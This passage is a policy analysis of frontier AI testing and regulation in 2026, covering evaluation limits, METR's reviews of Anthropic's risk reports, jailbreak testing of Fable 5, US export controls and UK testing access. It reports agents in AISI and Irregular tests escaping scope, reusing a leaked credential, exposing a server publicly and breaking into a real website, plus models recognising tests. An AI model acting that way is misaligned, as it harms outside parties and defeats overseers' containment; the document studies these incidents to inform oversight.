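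Some models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

A test result applies to one version of a model in one configuration, and it starts to go out of date as soon as the developer changes either. After the institute's test, the developer may train the model further, adjust its filters or connect it to new tools. Even without further training, the instructions and software around a model strongly affect how it behaves. Those used in ChatGPT made OpenAI's models far less likely to attack infrastructure, and a change in the other direction could presumably undo much of that.

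Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on V8. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the test supplies known flaws and their patches, and allows five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. The score measures skill at exploiting a flaw that someone else has found, which is only part of a real attack.

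The research organisation RAND recommends tests with active defenders, partly because capture-the-flag puzzles may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Zero Energy already has this problem. Once every new model solves a range in every run, testers can still compare speed and cost, but they can no longer find the limits of a model's abilities. AISI needed five months to build a test that the next generation of models solved on the first try, so testers will need a steady supply of new ranges and people to build them.

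### When the test itself causes harm

Harder and more realistic tests are also riskier to run. AISI learned this in July 2026, when agents in one of its evaluations acted outside the simulated network. OpenAI (2026) described the events in a statement on 4 August.

The evaluation started on 25 July. Agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the models' filters. The instructions named the target networks and listed several systems as out of bounds, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, and it considers this gap in the instructions a possible cause. Two of the events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another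 developer.

In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential for the code-sharing platform GitHub that the other developer's agent had left in public view. It also tried to get around limits on accounts and requests, and registered with outside network services. In the other, it made a server inside the test environment reachable from the public internet and loaded it with code to attack software on the range. The plan failed, and AISI found no evidence that outside machines had contacted the server. RAND has seen similar behaviour in its own tests, where one model used the progress another had made against the same target.

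AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. This was quick compared with the summer's other incidents, and it is a good reason to monitor network traffic while agents are running. But AISI is a specialist government body, and its agents had still been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

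On 29 July, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about a separate case. Irregular had told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. The target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. A single mistake at a shared testing firm can affect every developer that uses it.

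Cutting off the internet would prevent much of this, but it would also make the test less realistic, so the results may understate what an agent can do. Testers often compromise by letting agents install software only through an internal service, but at OpenAI the agents used that service to get out. Probably no set-up is both fully realistic and fully safe, so testers have to decide how much risk each run justifies.

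OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. It wants to agree with them in advance on internet access, weakened safeguards, how to handle credentials, what to monitor, when to stop a run, and how to report incidents. Irregular is writing a paper on safe containment. Both efforts are voluntary. A government that required more testing would also be requiring more of these runs, so it would make sense to set minimum containment standards at the same time and apply them to government institutes as well as companies.

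### Why release is a late trigger

A rule that requires testing before release is based on the assumption that the danger begins at release. This is largely true of misuse, because criminals cannot use a model they cannot access. Once an open-weight model is released, no one can prevent its spread.

Even flawless testing before every release would not have prevented the 2026 Hugging Face attack or the entry into the Medicare portal. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agent that entered the portal was also internal. Similarly, Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July 2026 was one it used only inside the company, which its *Risk Report* (2026) calls "Model 2". A rule that requires testing only before release could make such internal use more common, since a company can avoid the test by not releasing its best model.

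One objection to an earlier trigger is that internal use has no clear starting point. A model changes throughout its training, researchers try unfinished versions, and an institute cannot examine them all. A rule that made staff wait for permission before every experiment would also slow safety work, which requires running the models.

The objection has some force, but developers have already picked such a moment themselves. OpenAI says it now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything its agents do. Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment. If the companies can identify when internal use begins, a law can probably use the same point. It is less clear that developers would keep to these checks under pressure. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the compliance framework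 Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

Even a check before internal use would have come too late for some of these events. OpenAI's agents first got around their limits in May, during training. Such a check also requires running the unproven model. Developers therefore need containment and monitoring from the first training runs in which a model can use tools. Tests of dangerous abilities make most sense before wide internal use, and tests of safeguards before release, because the safeguards aren't in their final form until then.

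### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can examine a developer without waiting for a release. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has since reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports in more depth. These reviews are the best evidence yet of how far an outsider can confirm a company's claim that its models are safe.

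In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the company based its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In several of the supporting claims, Anthropic commits only to "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely". It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

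On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

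That agreement is fragile. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and the results on Zero Energy show how fast that can happen. Agreement on this basis also means that the reviewers confirmed the company's conclusion but not most of its reasons.

In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and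 the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Later evidence is a reasonable way to check a forecast, but it isn't available to someone who has to decide before release.

Limited access was part of the problem. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it asked for no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Also in October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

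Two further documents followed on 5 November, both based on much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have been unlikely to realise this.

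METR's greater access came with tighter limits on what it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help its competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but outsiders cannot reproduce its reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

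Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because an auditor needs a standard to check against, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop as long as everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, the redactions also keep other researchers from improving the methods.

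Others doubt that METR is the right body. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against its being a rubber stamp. But in each of these reviews it ended up agreeing that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond to a finding that the risk was high. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, which is harder to answer.

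## How the US government gets access to models before release

Like METR, the US government can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. But in June 2026, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back most of a launch. Neither intervention followed a published procedure. Critics now say the United States licenses AI models without a licensing law.

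### Agreements with the federal testing centre

The government's older way of getting access to new models is through CAISI's agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said it expected someone to find one eventually, and that narrower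 jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, exist for every model on the market.

A developer that submits to testing gets advice about its model but no assurance that the government won't intervene later. The centre has no power to clear models, so CEPA, a think tank, overstates the centre's role when it describes Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared" by the government before launch.

### The terms of the June order

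Executive Order 14409 created a second route to pre-release access and put security agencies in charge of it. The order gave them 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets the developer of a covered model give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Early access is meant to help partners such as operators of critical infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model.

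The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Summaries often count from public release, which will usually be later. Thirty days is a maximum. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). A month is long enough for most hacking tests, but not for catching very rare behaviour.

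The benchmark tests only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Access also depends on a planned release, so the order does not make clear when the government could ask for an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the clause that matters most because it rejects an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. It also points out that the order still builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, gives the clause less weight, arguing that Trump could not have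 created a permit system on his own authority.

The clause also protects developers less than it seems to. It limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but another provision preserves departments' existing legal authority. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot sue the government for treating the voluntary framework as compulsory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

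### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's new model. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of the safeguards, meant for institutions that Anthropic had invited to use it for cybersecurity. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, already had access to Mythos through this invitation programme, according to Fortune (2026).

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. In it, the department told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

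The letter did not give details of the security concern, and public accounts of what prompted it conflict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5 that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An official gave a similar account in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and said that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release.

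Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The value of withdrawing Fable 5 depends on how much more an attacker could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 than with models already on sale. If Anthropic is right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same, the withdrawal achieved very little, since attackers could have switched models. The government could have answered this question with a comparison of the two models, but it has not published one. It has not released the jailbreak report either, though withholding it might be justified if the method still works.

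Many observers suspected that the export controls were retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This evidence does not prove retaliation, and the suspicion is hard to check because the government published no reasons for the order.

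In late June the department partly cleared Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of known institutions, and Fortune took the continued restriction on Fable 5 as a sign that officials were worried about making the technology widely available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It had added filters that pass some cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In that explanation, he did not say what test the model had failed in June or passed by July.

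### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used its export-control powers by sending an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never nearly this broadly. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

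Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers check its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that basis weak. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. The letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

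The harder legal problem is whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back, without receiving the weights or the code.

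The department's past positions weaken its case. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access by foreigners. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard essay points to a close parallel in ordinary software. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

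Rozenshtein considers it more promising to argue that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to build hacking tools. This would support limits on such answers, but the letter restricted the entire models. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public and had to guess which rules it cited. The Harvard essay's more sceptical reading looks stronger given the published text. Anthropic objected to the order but complied. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

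The order could also have made the alleged weakness harder to fix. It cut off foreign employees' access to the models, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to solve the problem. A rule aimed at foreign buyers of chips is poorly suited to a company whose safety staff come from many countries.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to everyone at launch. On 26 June it announced that it would start with a small group of trusted partners instead, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. The consultancy RANE (2026) says the government also vetted them.

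This time there was no letter and no licence requirement. OpenAI had shown officials the models and its launch plans in advance, and it agreed to their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the outcome "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as possible. The company also said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

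The public knows even less about the reasons for this delay than about the Fable 5 order. OpenAI did not describe a specific flaw, and the government published no findings. The natural explanation is concern about hacking, but it is unclear what officials learned in those twelve days that made them comfortable with a full release.

The delay restricted only customers. It had no bearing on OpenAI's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face three days after the green light.

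### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that these events amount to licensing. He set it out in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to the subject in October in the journal Lawfare. A licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it and when it may go on sale. Conner argues that the administration now does all three for frontier models, because it sets the standard with a classified benchmark, helps choose the early users and decides when a wider launch can go ahead. He writes that these steps create a licensing system only in combination.

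A licensing system also needs a penalty for acting without a licence. In Conner's view, the Fable 5 order provided one. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it would have understood that refusing might lead to the same treatment.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration maintains that the framework is voluntary and balances American leadership in AI against growing worries about cybersecurity. The administration can point to the no-licensing clause and to OpenAI's agreement to the request. Sacks presented the Fable 5 order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had refused to fix a dangerous product. On this account, the government reacted to one emergency and made one request, rather than requiring its approval for every model.

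Some people on the other side of politics agree with Conner. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the same writer said that events had proved this correct. That forecast deserves some weight because it came true within a month. But neither intervention used the framework itself, since agencies reportedly finished it only in early August. Officials used export law against Anthropic and informal pressure on OpenAI. Reddy is therefore not quite right to say, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, that the government had "used" the voluntary system to shape both releases.

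The better test is whether a developer can refuse. According to the government, Anthropic refused a request and received a binding order. OpenAI agreed to a request and avoided an order. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that it agreed because it feared export controls, but it did present the agreement as the best way to get wider access for its customers, which suggests that it did not feel free to launch on its own.

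Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the government's request to OpenAI as showing that Anthropic was not singled out, because the government was extending its approach to another developer. This weakens the theory that the government acted only to punish Anthropic, but officials may still have been harsher with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they liked.

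The argument holds for these two releases but is less convincing as a description of a standing system. A licensing system blocks every covered product until the authority approves it, and nobody has shown that developers now need approval for each new model. "Veto" better describes the power the government demonstrated in June, because it can stop a release when it wants to without having to examine the others. A veto may be worse for developers than a licence, because they cannot tell in advance what will trigger it. It may also protect the public less, since a dangerous model could be released simply because no official took an interest.

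Publishing the framework would settle much of this, but the administration has declined to do so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several uncertainties, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Any limit on sharing matters a good deal to the UK, whose institute depends on access to American models.

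### How a licence under a statute would differ

Congress could replace this informal veto with a licence that has public terms. The table compares what happened in June with what a well-drafted statute would normally provide.

| Feature | Practice in June 2026 | Licence under a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No published standard; the benchmark was still in preparation | Published thresholds, though parts of the tests may stay secret |
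| Deadline | None; 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6 | A fixed period, and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it |
| Reasons | Not published | A written decision |
| Appeal | Possible lawsuit against the export order; no formal decision to appeal in OpenAI's case | Review by a court or tribunal |
| Equal treatment | A letter to one company and a request to another | The same rules for every developer above the threshold |

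Anthropic wants something close to the right-hand column. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the letter arrived. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. When Anthropic protested against the June order, it repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Its support for such a power makes its complaint more credible than a general objection to regulation would be, although large developers can also afford a licensing process more easily than small ones.

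A published standard would have helped most with Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, no developer could launch a new model, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. A statute would have to set how much additional harm a jailbreak must make possible before the government can act. Officials would then have had to show that Fable 5 met that threshold, and Anthropic could have contested their evidence.

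However, a licence granted before launch would not have prevented the dispute, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5 and did not learn of the alleged weakness until later. Any workable statute would therefore also need an emergency power to restrict a model already in use. Conner accepts this and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn them.

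Speed is the best argument for leaving the government some discretion. An "is informed" letter can take effect within hours, while a regulator that must consult, give reasons and hear an appeal may need weeks, which is too long if attackers are about to use a model to break into hospitals. A statute can let the regulator act first and explain within a few days. The June order took effect quickly but came without an explanation, and the government never had to defend its evidence before an independent body.

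Licensing has its own drawbacks. Developers update their models often, and requiring approval for every change would delay safety fixes as well as new abilities. Developers could also train their models to meet the published criteria, so a model might pass the test without being much safer. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

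Foreign competition can be used to argue both for and against licensing AI models. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, warns that each unpredictable pause in access to American models gives businesses and governments abroad a reason to adopt Chinese ones, which are nearly as capable and cheaper. It concludes that the US needs the kind of body that the June order was written to avoid. A European customer can plan around a fixed 30-day review, but not around a model that suddenly becomes unavailable on a Friday evening. However, an American licence would not affect Chinese open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

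The bills before Congress differ on who should hold such a power, but all would need an agency with enough expert staff to use it well. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" of approval, PYMNTS reported.

### CAISSI's budget, leadership and independence

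The federal testing centre is poorly equipped for a larger role. It has to keep up with the same models as AISI, its British counterpart, but it has far less money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and as of early November the head of NIST was running the centre as acting director. Developers negotiate testing terms with the centre model by model, and it seems unlikely to be able to insist on its terms while its leadership keeps changing.

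The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had called for policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI has reason to prefer working with technical staff who use a known method to receiving sudden requests from the White House.

The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

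Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge of such policy. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

The official explanation is plausible, though it may not be complete. In June the Commerce Department, the security agencies and the White House all helped decide which models the public could use, and a small centre inside NIST could easily be left out. The centre was also never fully independent. It already answered to Lutnick, a political appointee, who had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months before the move became public.

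CAISSI's halt to publication is more worrying than its new reporting line. An examiner can work for politicians and still be a useful check if it publishes its methods and results, because outside researchers can then spot conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. CAISSI's staff now work closer to the officials who decide on releases, and outsiders can no longer see what the staff tell them. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

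## How the UK gets access, and whether to make it a legal duty

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on the same few American companies as CAISSI, and British ministers have no power comparable to the export-control letter that stopped Fable 5. In September 2026 AISI twice failed to get access to new models, once because Anthropic did not submit one and once because the White House intervened. Ministers negotiated renewed access within weeks. The government wants to keep relying on negotiation, but some of its own MPs want a law giving AISI a right to test.

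### What AISI offers developers

AISI's access stems from the promise developers made at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In 2025 the government added memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are statements of intent without legal force, and they also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services. The working terms remain private, including how long before launch AISI receives a model and what it may publish.

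In return, AISI's specialists look for weaknesses in a developer's model before criminals do, at public expense. AISI has more than 100 of these specialists, according to a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). They can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of real attacks, which few private testers can match. Customers and governments also give some weight to AISI's judgement, as when it backed OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its Astra models. AISI is not a regulator, so a company can show it a flaw without risking a fine or a ban.

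However, large developers depend on AISI much less than it depends on them, because they can also hire private firms to test their models by attacking them. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, has compared AISI's funding of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. AISI's share is less than £1 for every £25,000.

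### How access has failed

Some developers withheld access from the start. According to Rowe, the MPs who criticised this in 2024 considered it a breach of the Bletchley agreement. But the agreement had no penalties for a breach.

On 9 September 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The previous version, Mythos 5, had taken some of the unauthorised actions in AISI's own hacking tests that summer, according to *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026).

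Two weeks later, the obstacle was the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. The explanation was "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. "Declined" may be a little unfair, since the company's own government had asked it to hold models back.

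The request was a bigger problem for AISI than Anthropic's earlier decision. British ministers can try to persuade a company that wants goodwill in Britain, but they have much less to offer when the objection comes from Washington. The request also bears on whether the secret US framework lets developers share models with other governments, which is still an open question. In September, at least, the White House expected to get access before other governments did.

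On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with developers and the US to retain AISI's access. The talks took place at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said AISI was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported this as a return to testing after the White House hold, and in November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. But Narayan announced no terms and did not tell Parliament whether American testers would still go first. The White House may have dropped its demand or finished its reviews.

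### The AI bill that never reached Parliament

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers.

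Keir Starmer's government never introduced that law. It delayed the bill several times, reportedly in part because ministers wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan thanked the speakers and then talked about economic growth, citing new investment and "AI growth zones" in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025).

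Andy Burnham's government took over in July 2026 and soon came under pressure to legislate. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates their work, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress. A law that addressed these concerns might not require anyone to test frontier models before release, so broad support for "an AI bill" does not imply broad support for compulsory testing.

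Narayan's position shifted. In August he defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek. At Labour's autumn conference he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses humans), because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

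John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, considers this an overstatement. A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the material's owners, but that is not a ban on training. The copyright argument is also irrelevant to a testing law, which would mostly apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares AISI's experts to the first four factory inspectors, whom the government appointed in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Narayan used the comparison to argue that expertise matters as much as legislation. But the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, whereas AISI's staff still have to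 ask for access.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

On 19 October the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could reach AI developers. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. It brings more companies under direct regulation, including data centres, firms that run other organisations' IT, and designated "critical suppliers", as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains.

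According to Smith, a critic of the clause, ministers could reach AI companies through the last of these categories. If an energy company uses an AI model, or builds its own system on one that anyone can download, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier, even if the developer has no office in Britain. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to run tests itself, and impose sanctions if it refused.

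The government describes a more modest aim of understanding how AI security incidents happen and stopping them from happening again, Telecompaper reports. A week before the clause appeared, Narayan said that ministers were looking at how to identify near misses and reduce AI risks that spread across organisations. Smith's reading and the government's can both be right, because a broad power can be used for a narrow purpose. Secondary legislation will determine how much of the power ministers use.

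Even on Smith's reading, the clause does not create a general duty to test before release, because it depends on a link to an essential service. A model might be on sale for months before an energy company or a hospital relied on it, and a model that a developer uses only internally would probably never qualify. The clause is better suited to the risk that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt many essential services at once.

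Smith objects that the discretion is too wide, that the power has no geographical limit, and that Parliament had little time to examine it. The government introduced the clause in the House of Lords at the last stage where substantial changes are normal, and Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs can still reject changes made in the Lords, but they usually have only a few hours to consider them.

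The complaint about scrutiny is fair, and the use of secondary legislation makes it more serious. Parliament can normally approve or reject such legislation but not amend it, so MPs may never get to vote on the detail of what ministers can demand from an AI company. The promised consultation helps companies by letting them object, but it doesn't replace a vote. The wide geographical reach is easier to defend, because a power that applied only within the UK would miss almost every frontier developer.

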